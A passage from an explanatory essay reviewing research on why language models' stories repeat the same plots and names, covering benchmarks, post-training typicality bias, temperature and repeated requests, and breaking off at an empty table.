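The experiments on plot mostly compare stories in pairs. NoveltyBench is closer to the calculation at the start of this section, because Zhang and colleagues took ten fresh samples per prompt at a temperature of 1 and counted the different outputs. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, all now superseded. The table gives some of the averages and the utility score, which also accounts for quality and has a maximum of 10.

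| Model | Different outputs in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The large commercial models gave two or three different outputs in ten attempts. The most concentrated model in the earlier table, in which a single type has 90% of the probability, would average about 1.9. Other distributions could give the same average, and the classifier that counts the outputs makes errors, so the average is only a rough guide to how concentrated a model is.

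Smaller models usually produced more varied outputs than larger ones in the same family, but Llama 3.1 405B averaged 3.20, more than the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B. High variety did not always make the outputs useful. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count of all 20 models, but its utility was below GPT-4o's because many of its varied outputs were poor.

The benchmark's prompts ask for jokes, dice rolls and car recommendations as well as stories, so its averages are weak evidence about fiction in particular. But one of the printed examples is close to a storyteller's task. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, and the five answers they print are Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist again, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight of the researchers answered the same question with Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Across 100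 such prompts, the eight people gave more varied answers than most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at one institution.

### Switching to another company's model

The experiments on stories suggest that a user who tires of one model's stories can get more variety by trying another company's model. The gain seems smaller than one might hope, because different companies' models share some habits.

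In Thennal D K and Hatzel's data, a story by one model was nearly always closer to another model's story than to a human's. Xu and colleagues found the same with their plot scores. For 40 prompts, they scored Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4 instead of Llama 3's own. If the two models tended to write different plots, GPT-4 would seldom have repeated Llama 3's, and the scores would have risen toward the human level. They rose by only 0.6 points on the television summaries and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, while human stories were more than 6 points ahead.

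Stories by the same model still resemble each other more than they resemble stories by other models. Thennal D K and Hatzel's annotators compared a reference story with two others, one by the same model and one by a different model. They judged the same model's story to be more similar 88.9% of the time, in 18 triplets. A second company's model is therefore likely to produce a story that differs more from the first than a fresh sample from the same model would, but less than a human writer's would.

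For *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of similarity between models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 fresh answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. The queries were of many kinds and based on real conversations with chatbots. The sampling used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Within a single model, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 for the American GPT-4o and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. These two used some of the same phrases, such as "sleek, without compromising", when describing a collection of phone cases.

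Jiang and colleagues compared these values with the similarity of answers to unrelated queries, which falls between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because two answers about phone cases will be more similar to each other than to an essay about oxygen, whoever writes them. A better baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same query that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this on answers that Jiang's team had given them and found a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

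The lower end of the range between models, 0.71, is therefore no higher than you would expect from two different ideas. The critique weakens the evidence, but some of the effect remains under the stricter test, because the answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did.

Another statistic from Jiang and colleagues shows why a count needs a reference point. For each query they pooled the 1,250 answers, took the 50 most similar to one another, and found that about eight models had written them. If models never overlapped, all 50 would come from one model. If a model's identity made no difference, the 50 would be a random draw, and the formula from the start of this section would give 25 × (1 − 0.96^50), or about 21.8 models. (Schaeffer and colleagues get 21.9, because the same answer cannot be drawn twice.) Eight is well above one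 and well below 22, so the models overlap but keep recognisable differences.

The two teams also disagree about the metaphors models give for time. Jiang and colleagues' models seemed to give two main answers, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them all, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the answers form one dominant group with a long tail of rarer ones.

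A user would find this hardly less repetitive than two groups. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, so five of them drawn at random would all use the river about 45% of the time. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so metaphors for other topics would probably repeat less.

Stories from different models can share similar ideas but differ in style. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that each model has an idiolect, its own way of writing, much as individual people do. In a small example of this, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B favoured the name Tiber in its English stories, while Ministral 3 14B favoured Elias. Switching to a second model may well change the style and the names even if the plot is familiar.

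### Does regenerating give a different result?

One study seems to point the other way. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) suggest that a dissatisfied user need not rewrite the prompt. They write that simply regenerating (taking another fresh sample) "may yield substantially different, and potentially better, results".

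They gave 12 models ten prompts and drew 100 samples for each combination, about 12,000 in all. Every prompt asked for creative uses for a plastic bottle, a standard test of divergent thinking. An automated system scored each idea from 1 to 5 for originality, and the average over the list was the score for the response. A statistical model then divided the variance of these scores among four sources:

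| Source of variance | Originality |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.43% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.07% |
| Repeated samples of the same model and prompt | 10.56% |

The last row supports the claim about regenerating. A share of 10.56% means that the standard deviation among repeated samples is about a third of the standard deviation of all the scores. Haase and colleagues also cite a higher figure, 33.70%, but it applies to the number of ideas in a list, and a second list may be much longer than the first without containing any new kind of idea.

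Variance in originality scores doesn't measure variety of content either, because each score measures how good or unusual one output is by itself, while variety depends on how the outputs compare with one another. Suppose a judge scores ten stories in which Elias keeps his lamp burning through a storm. The scores might run from 2 to 5 because some of the stories are better told, but all ten have the same plot. If ten stories with different plots each scored 4, the variance would be zero.

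The percentages also depend on which models and prompts the researchers included. In one prompt, they told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and in another they suggested fields such as survival and science fiction. If all ten prompts had been plain paraphrases, the prompt's share would have been smaller and the share of repeated samples larger, even if the models behaved the same way. The lists also contained about 48 ideas on average, and the average originality of a long list varies less than the originality of a single idea. Single stories might therefore differ more in originality from one sample to the next than these lists did.

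Haase and colleagues compared the ideas themselves by counting exact repeats. Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique. But two ideas counted as the same only if their wording matched, apart from capital letters, final punctuation and surrounding spaces. "Build a miniature greenhouse" and "Make a tiny greenhouse" would count as two ideas, so the 99.5% is evidence of varied wording, and GPT 5.1 may still have often repeated the same ideas in different words.

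The advice to sample several times is reasonable for a user who wants a better story, because more attempts give more chances of a good one. But there is little reason to expect a different story, because fresh samples mostly had similar plots in the experiments that compared them.

### The prompt and the human writers

Much of the evidence comes from prompts that leave almost everything open, such as "Write a story", which do nothing to steer a model away from its most common setting. Most users probably have some genre, character or occasion in mind. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a companion study in which removing the five pictograms from the prompt raised the share of near-duplicate stories from 38% to 71%. Requiring a few objects therefore reduced repetition considerably, but more than a third of the stories were still near-duplicates. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with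 more complex prompts but give no figures.

Ghods and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o, short premises from Reddit. On a combined measure of variation in style, human writers scored 2.11 and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.50. The models no longer scored lower when they were given the first half of 100 other human stories and asked to finish them. Human writers scored 1.49 on these stories, and the models scored between 1.67 and 2.40. Embeddings no longer separated the human writing from the models' writing either.

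Unlike stories sampled from a fixed prompt, each completion began from a different person's characters, setting and conflict, so much of the variety was already in the input. The students warn that their results may have more to do with weak measures than with the models. Still, their experiment suggests that the sameness comes largely from how a model fills in a prompt that specifies very little, rather than from an inability to write anything else.

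The choice of human writers matters as much as the prompt. Thennal D K and Hatzel's human stories came from popular contributors to one forum, and other groups might vary more or less. There are no human results for the time metaphor. People might choose the river nearly as often as models do, because it has been a common image since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing service, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

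These experiments compare stories by many people with stories by a single model, which may also be the wrong comparison. One novelist who wrote ten stories from the same premise, with no memory of the earlier ones, might well repeat a plot. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a person asked again to recommend a car will probably name the same one. A crowd is the right comparison if a thousand readers would otherwise have read a thousand authors, but a single author would be fairer for one reader who wants ten stories from one assistant. None of these experiments compares a model with a single author.

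The stories were also short: Hamilton and Mimno's averaged 640 words, and Thennal D K and Hatzel's were even shorter. A novel-length text gives a model many more chances to depart from its usual patterns or return to them.

Model size is less of a concern. Hamilton and Mimno used small models to save money, but report that larger models from the same families tell similar stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time, and found their stories no more varied than those of mid-sized open models.

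It is harder to tell whether newer models vary more. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested particular models at one point in time and didn't follow the trend. The 15 newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.805 between answers to the same prompt. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported a year earlier, but the two studies used different prompts. None of the experiments on stories sampled GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

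## Why fresh samples converge

*Verbalized Sampling* (Jiayi Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote separately from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam doesn't know why. The opening would suit many other stories, so the repetition must come from probabilities the model learned in training. Most researchers trace it to post-training, but they disagree about which stage is responsible. By some measures, post-training makes stories more varied.

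### A preference for the familiar

To collect preference data for post-training, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The model then learns to produce answers like the ones they chose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that these raters have a typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in, so when two stories are equally good, raters may choose the more conventional one more often.

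To turn this into a formula, the researchers count a text as typical if a base model, meaning one that has had no post-training, gives it a high probability. Let p₀(y | x) be that probability, where x is the prompt and y is a complete text. The reward implied by the raters' choices is then

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x)

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out later. Here q is the true quality of the text, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters respond to quality alone.

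Reinforcement learning then looks for the distribution p with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This problem has a known solution, in which ∝ means "proportional to":

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Inserting the biased reward produces a second power of p₀, which combines with the first:

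p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(x, y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all texts of equal quality, so it cancels. The model then uses the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters have any such bias.

Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good stories with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The table also shows a larger exponent and the chance that two fresh samples are the same story.

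| Exponent | First story | Second story | Third story | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The favourite gains although it is no better than the others, because the bias breaks the tie.

The formula applies to complete texts, so its effect on kinds of story can be different. Suppose the first 0.5 belongs to a kind of story that the base model tells in ten equally likely ways, at 0.05 each, while the other two kinds have a single version each. Squaring the probability of every version gives the first kind a total of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, and gives the other two 0.09 and 0.04. The first kind's share falls from 50% to 16%, and the second's rises from 30% to 58%. A typicality bias can therefore favour a formulaic kind of story over a more common one that comes in many versions.

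To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. For every standard deviation by which one answer was more typical than the other, its odds of getting the higher rating rose by 42–47%. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though in one of them GPT-4 had made the choices.

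However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, fluent answer may be more probable and more helpful than a clumsy one, and a rater who prefers it is not biased. None of the datasets consists of judgments about fiction, either.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula. The researchers measured typicality as the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text, which is 200 times as large for a text of 200 tokens. The equivalent α for such a text is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. If β is 0.1, the exponent is about 1.03, whereas inserting 0.57 directly would give 6.7. Even an exponent of 1.03 matters when the probabilities of whole texts differ enormously. If one text's tokens are on average 35% more probable than another's, 200 tokens make it e⁶⁰ times as likely, and the extra 0.03 in the exponent multiplies that ratio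 by a further 5 or 6. The bias could therefore make predictable prose considerably more common, but the squaring example only illustrates the mechanism and doesn't indicate how strong it is.

### Which stage narrows the stories?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that Tulu 3's poems lost more than half of their variety before preference training began, so that training can't be the whole explanation. They could compare the stages of training because the model's developers released a version from each. Average embedding distance, as a percentage, fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after training on example answers and 10.8 after preference training. Raters' preferences may still have played an indirect part, since other post-trained models often write the example answers.

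In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the same stages in two lines of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The Think line is trained to reason before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured the embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over all the tasks.

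| Line | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. Only two models wrote the Think line's example answers, and a model trained to imitate two teachers picks up their narrow range. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources, which left more variety for preference training to remove. The comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation, because the Instruct line started from the Think version that had already learned from its two teachers. Training on the broader examples then restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

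Reinforcement learning does not always reduce the variety of a model's output. Six further versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, mostly with rewards for things like correct answers or working code, and kept 93% of its diversity on average. They kept nearly all of it on stories, but their stories were no better than the base model's. An automated judge preferred them about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the fully post-trained models' stories.

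The OLMo results fit those of Thennal D K and Hatzel, whose least repetitive model was the Instruct version with only example answers. The two later versions were more repetitive, and each one's stories closely resembled the other's.

Reasoning before writing seems to be a minor factor. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip it, embedding distance on stories rose by only 0.046, while post-training had lowered it by 0.34. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

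How strongly samples converge can still depend on the input. A chatbot wraps every message in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues tested story completion and other open-ended tasks and found that these markers significantly restrict what a model writes. The wording of the request matters too. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems with their probabilities, diversity stayed near 30% after every training stage, so the model could still write poems that the plain request seldom produced.

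### Looking for the lighthouse in the training data

None of this explains why so many stories feature a lighthouse. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search OLMo 3's data for the 11 words that dominate generated stories. The table gives the rates per million words for five of them. The last column covers the stories by all four models in their experiment, including OLMo.

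| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Stories in post-training data | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 198 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, which makes post-training the likeliest place to find the cause. But even there, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The true share may be somewhat higher. Hamilton and Mimno used a classifier to find the stories, and in a test a quarter of the texts that it labelled as fiction were something else. The share rises from stage to stage:

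| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference pairs | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The stages add up to 3,010, slightly fewer than the total Hamilton and Mimno report.) Most of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Only about 3% of the WildChat stories contain a core word, compared with 20.4% in a dataset used to train models to follow several instructions at once.

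A model that copied the overall frequencies in its data would use a core word in 4% of its stories, or in 11% if it copied only the last stage. The four models used one in 88.3% of theirs. The generated stories also rank the words differently. Mayors are more common than lighthouses in all three collections of existing text, but lighthouses are 15 times as common as mayors in the generated stories. Elara is the most common of the three names in the post-training stories and the least common in the generated ones. Sharpening the frequencies wouldn't produce these reversals, because raising two probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gap between them but keeps their order.

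Overall frequency may be the wrong measure, though. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games or American cartoons, presumably because users asked for it. A model given only "Write a story" may draw mainly on the answers to similarly bare requests. If most of those answers feature a lighthouse, frequency could still explain much of the convergence. Hamilton and Mimno don't report that share, but they found the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction.

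The counts also leave out half of the preference data, because Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the winning story in each pair. Preference training teaches a model the difference between the winner and the loser. If lighthouses are just as common in the losing stories, the pairs provide no signal in favour of them. But training could still make lighthouses much more likely if they are rare overall and appear almost only in winning stories.

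Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training favours the "safest" stories, though they present this as a conjecture and leave the test to future work. Some of the stories in the data contain crude humour or adult content, which OLMo 3 seldom writes, and a lonely lighthouse keeper is unlikely to offend anyone. Safety could explain why a model avoids certain material, but a bakery is as harmless as a lighthouse, so something else must explain why a model writes about one rather than the other. A typicality bias could do so if base models already favour lighthouses when someone asks for a story without giving details, but nobody in these studies measured whether they do.

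### Why temperature helps so little

A temperature of 0.5 squares probabilities and rescales them. A temperature of 2 would therefore undo an exponent of 2 if the software could apply it to complete stories. But the software applies temperature to one token at a time, so a higher temperature makes the choice of every word more random, including the words that keep the sentences coherent, when the user only wanted a different premise.

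The temperature increases people use in practice are also small compared with a strong bias. With an exponent of 5, the favourite in the earlier example has a probability of 92%. A temperature of 1.4 reduces the exponent to 5/1.4, or about 3.6, which still gives the favourite a probability of 83%.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tried 20 combinations of settings on the three OLMo versions, with temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.85 to 1.0. Only the version without preference training became noticeably less repetitive at higher temperatures, and even at 1.0 its stories were seldom closer to a human story than to another model's.

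Top-p had no consistent effect, as one would expect if a single token has nearly all the probability at each point that decides the plot. If that token has 96%, a top-p of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 leaves it as the only choice, and a top-p of 1.0 also allows the tokens that share the other 4%.

The experiment relied on the judge, the least accurate of the three automatic methods. Because the temperature changed for all three versions at once, comparing them could also miss part of a change they shared. The highest setting was only 1.0, the usual default, but Yun and colleagues report that the narrowing persists at higher temperatures. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems at temperatures up to 1.4. At every temperature, a plain request gave a worse combination of diversity and quality than their own prompt.

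### When variety seems to rise

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with post-trained versions on 100 story prompts, and found that preference training increased what they call effective semantic diversity. They argue that variety is worth little if the outputs are bad, since random words are extremely varied. For two stories a and b, their measure is

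effective diversity = V(a) × V(b) × (1 − Sim(a, b))

where V is a story's quality and Sim is the similarity of the two stories' ideas and themes. GPT-4.1 mini judged both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Quality enters the formula twice, so a gain in quality can easily outweigh a rise in similarity. Suppose a model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 before preference training, which gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If training raises the quality to 0.8 and the similarity to 0.5, the score becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. This is a 60% increase, even though the stories are much more alike.

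The actual results follow this pattern. Between models trained only on example answers and models trained with reinforcement learning, effective diversity rose by 2.76 standard deviations and quality by 5.79, while the same judge's ratings of diversity without the quality weighting fell by 4.67. These numbers are so large partly because each model counts as a single average over all the prompts. They show a consistent direction, but not how different the stories would seem to a reader. Shypula and colleagues also adapted the test to computer programs, where they could discard every program that didn't run. Among the programs that worked, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates, but they wrote so many more working programs that they still scored higher on effective diversity.

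Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of the same stories in four ways, and the results don't agree either. The table shows both studies' results on story prompts.

| Measure | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Base to final Think model | 0.54 to 0.20 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Effective number of different stories in 16 | Base to final Think model | 6.9 to about 2.6 | Karouzos and colleagues |
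| Variety of n-grams | Base to final Think model | 0.23 to 0.80 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Contradictions between stories | Final Think model | 1.12, where more than 1 means mostly contradictory | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Judge's rating of diversity | Example answers to reinforcement learning | Falls | Shypula and colleagues |
| The same rating weighted by quality | Example answers to reinforcement learning | Rises | Shypula and colleagues |
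| Variety of n-grams | Example answers to reinforcement learning | Rises | Shypula and colleagues |

In both studies, post-training reduces the variety of stories on measures that compare what the stories are about and give no bonus for quality. Variety more than triples when measured by n-grams alone, but the base models' low score may be partly due to repetition within a text. Contradictions between stories are weak evidence of different plots, because two stories about Elias in a storm contradict each other if he lives in one and drowns in the other.

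Some of the lost variety may have been incoherent writing that readers wouldn't miss. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the OLMo base model because it couldn't write coherent stories. Incoherent texts are likely to be far apart in an embedding, so they would add to measured variety. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much of the loss came from fewer wrong answers and how much from less variety among the right ones. Less variety among right answers accounted for 83% of the loss on one test of following instructions, but less than 10% on one programming test. No one knows the corresponding figure for fiction, because stories have no right answers to check against.

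Jain and colleagues raise a different doubt. Earlier work found that token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token, falls during post-training. Their preliminary experiments suggest that functional diversity, the differences a user would find meaningful, "does not necessarily collapse" along with it. This is possible because each word within a sentence may be nearly certain while the premise still varies from sample to sample. But the finding covers many kinds of task, and for creative writing these judges may count a change of tone as meaningful even if the plot stays the same. Jain and colleagues also suggest that lighter post-training may explain why small open models repeat themselves less than large commercial ones.

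## Asking for another or a different story in the same conversation

When a user asks for another story in the same conversation, the model can avoid repeating its earlier story or imitate it. It may move the action from a lighthouse to a submarine, or it may write a second gentle 600-word fable that ends with a lesson.

A model can avoid some features of its first story while copying others. To measure this for a given feature, such as the heroine's name, one can divide the chance that the second story has it when the model can see the first by the chance that a story from a fresh conversation has it. A ratio below 1 means the model avoids the feature, and a ratio above 1 means the model copies it. By a rough version of this calculation, the ratio in Benzon's small trial was 0.4 for the name Elara and 0.9 for the fairy-tale plot.

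The difference matters even for a handful of stories. For the earlier model, which writes five types of story with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, five fresh stories include 2.87 types on average. If the model always avoided the types already in the conversation, five stories would include all five types. If it copied the type of an earlier story half the time and otherwise ignored the earlier stories, five stories would include 2.12 types on average. Asking again can therefore produce much more variety than fresh samples or somewhat less, and experiments with real models seem to give conflicting results about how well it works.

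### Eight answers from one model or from eight people

Zhang and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result, in a side experiment to NoveltyBench. They used the 100 prompts that they had written themselves, and collected eight answers to each from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. They compared four procedures:

- taking fresh samples of the same prompt
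- rewording the prompt each time
- adding a standing instruction that the model was "a producer of unique answers"
- keeping all earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one each time

Rewording and the standing instruction helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer, which the researchers call in-context regeneration, worked best by a clear margin. It brought all three models roughly level with the eight researchers who answered the same prompts. The models could evidently give many answers that seldom appeared in their fresh samples.

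The comparison favours the models, though, because the eight people answered each prompt separately and could overlap by accident. Two of them named Maryam Mirzakhani when the prompt asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, and two rolled a 20 on an imaginary 20-sided die. A model with its earlier answers in context can easily avoid such overlaps. Eight rolls of a real die would give 20 × (1 − 0.95⁸), or about 6.7, different numbers on average, so a model that lists eight different numbers scores higher than the die. Avoiding repeats is the right behaviour for someone who wants eight different stories, but it doesn't make one model as varied as a group of people.

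GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro even scored higher than the researchers on utility, which combines variety with quality. This part of the result is harder to trust, because the model that scores quality gives unusual ideas lower scores, according to the appendix to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* (Luo, King and colleagues, 2026). When the prompt asked for a topic for a book on world history, the scoring model gave "The Enlightenment in Europe" 10 out of 10 and a suggestion about Tibetan sky burials 2 out of 10. The chatbots may also have scored higher because they typically added a sentence of explanation, while many of the researchers' answers were single words, such as "Greg" for the horse.

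### Stories written to be as different as possible

Thennal D K and Hatzel tried something similar with whole stories and much newer models, and reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They kept their 44 Reddit prompts and grouped their ten models into four leading commercial models, three mid-sized open models, and the three versions of OLMo 3 7B.

The models in each group took turns writing stories. On its turn, a model received the original prompt, every story the group had written so far, and a request for another story from the same premise. The request ended with "Try to make it as different from previous stories as possible." If every commercial model wrote two stories per prompt, as in the main experiment, the model writing the last story was shown seven earlier ones, and the average across all the stories was 3.5.

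The instruction had some effect. A model's two stories for a prompt were each other's closest match less often than two fresh samples had been. But they were still mostly closer to each other than to the other models' stories, and the models' stories remained much more similar to one another than to the human ones. Thennal D K and Hatzel saw little improvement in overall diversity. They also noticed that GPT-5.2's stories tended to be the closest match whichever story served as the reference. A story near the middle of a group is fairly close to all the others, so GPT-5.2 may have written quite typical stories when asked for different ones.

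These verdicts come from the least accurate of the three automatic methods, a small model that the researchers had trained on GPT-5's judgments. However, most of its errors occurred when the reference was written by a person or when both candidates were by models other than the reference's author. The main conclusion depends on a different comparison, in which the reference is a model's story and the choice is between a human story and one by a different model. There, the small model agreed with 91.1% of the human judgments.

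The judge might also recognise the models' prose style and overlook a new plot. Thennal D K and Hatzel checked this on their ordinary stories by giving the judge GPT-5's plot notes instead of the full texts. The judge's agreement on the same comparison fell from 91.1% to 83.9%, a difference of only four judgments out of 56. Style may have helped the judge a little, but it can't explain most of the result. Stories written in successive turns of a conversation could still be harder to judge, because the training examples included no stories by models trying to differ from earlier ones.

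The design also leaves open whether the other models' stories helped or hindered each model. The stories gave it more to avoid, but also more examples of how a language model answers that prompt. A user normally has only one model's stories in the conversation, and Thennal D K and Hatzel did not test that simpler version.

### Why the results differ

The two studies used different measures, tasks, people, models and wording of the request. The difference in measure probably matters most, because it could produce the apparent conflict even if the models behaved the same way in both studies.

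NoveltyBench counts different answers, while Thennal D K and Hatzel's triplets show only which of two stories is closer to a third. Suppose the difference between two stories is a single number, and a model's two fresh stories are 1 unit apart. A rival model's story is 3 units from the first, and a human story is 10 units from it. Now suppose the user asks for something different, and the model's second story is 4 units from its first. NoveltyBench could well count two stories where it had counted one. In a triplet, the rival's story would now be closer to the first than the model's own second story is, so self-similarity would fall, but both would still be much closer to the first than the human story is.

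The direction of these changes fits both studies, though the actual fall in self-similarity was smaller because a model's own stories mostly remained the closest. Triplets can fail to detect even a large increase in variety. If every distance between model-written stories doubled, no verdict between two of those stories would change, and the human story would still be judged less similar as long as it was farther away than both.

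Counting has the opposite weakness, because a small change can make an answer count as new, though how small depends on the judge. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) instructs a model that rates the diversity of 15 texts to be generous "when minor shifts in character, setting, or literary device occur". NoveltyBench's rule is much stricter, but its classifier's errors lower high scores, so two sets that appear equally varied, such as the models' and the researchers', may not be.

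The task is the next most plausible explanation. A model asked for a different name for a horse has to change only one thing. A story with a fixed premise has dozens of things that can change, so the model can replace the heroine, her job and the town but keep the same plot and ending. NoveltyBench mixes stories with many shorter tasks, and its comparison with the eight researchers covers all the prompts together, so the models could have matched the researchers on average while doing much worse on stories.

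The human writers also differ between the studies. Zhang and colleagues expected a broader group to vary more than the eight of them did, and Thennal D K and Hatzel's popular forum stories may be a harder standard to meet. But this difference can't fully explain their result. When the reference is a model's story, the verdict depends on how far the human story is from the models' stories, not on how much the human writers differ from one another. Eight people who wrote very much like one another but unlike a chatbot would therefore lose those triplets just as often.

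Another possible explanation is that newer models are worse at departing from their earlier answers. No model took part in both experiments, so we can't rule this out directly. However, Thennal D K and Hatzel found the same pattern in leading commercial models and in small open ones, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a particular generation or size. The wording of the instruction is even less likely to be the cause. The models that received the stronger instruction, to be as different as possible, did worse, so wording could explain the conflict only if asking for more difference produced less.

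These results are compatible. When asked for something different, a model usually avoids repeating its answer, but the new story is still recognisably the kind that language models write. Running NoveltyBench's classifier on the stories that Thennal D K and Hatzel collected over successive turns would test this directly, because it would apply both measures to the same texts.

### Is asking again better than a fresh sample?

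A second story takes one more request whether the user asks in the same conversation or starts a new one, so the useful comparison gives both methods the same number of requests. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) come close to this comparison with CREATE, a benchmark of 931 questions about how two things are connected. One question asks for connections between the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A valid connection is that Vettel drove for the same team as Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner. The prompt asks for as many different connections as possible, so a single response is already a list.

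The score, creative utility, is a sum over all the connections a model gives. Each connection adds its quality multiplied by its distance from the nearest connection already counted. In the version used here, each connection counts 10% less than the one before. A false connection has a quality of zero, and one that closely resembles an earlier connection adds almost nothing.

Wadhwa and colleagues followed up once. They left the first answer in the conversation, restated the question and requested "more/different associations". For some models, they also collected several fresh answers and pooled them.

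| Model | One answer | First answer plus asking again | Several fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
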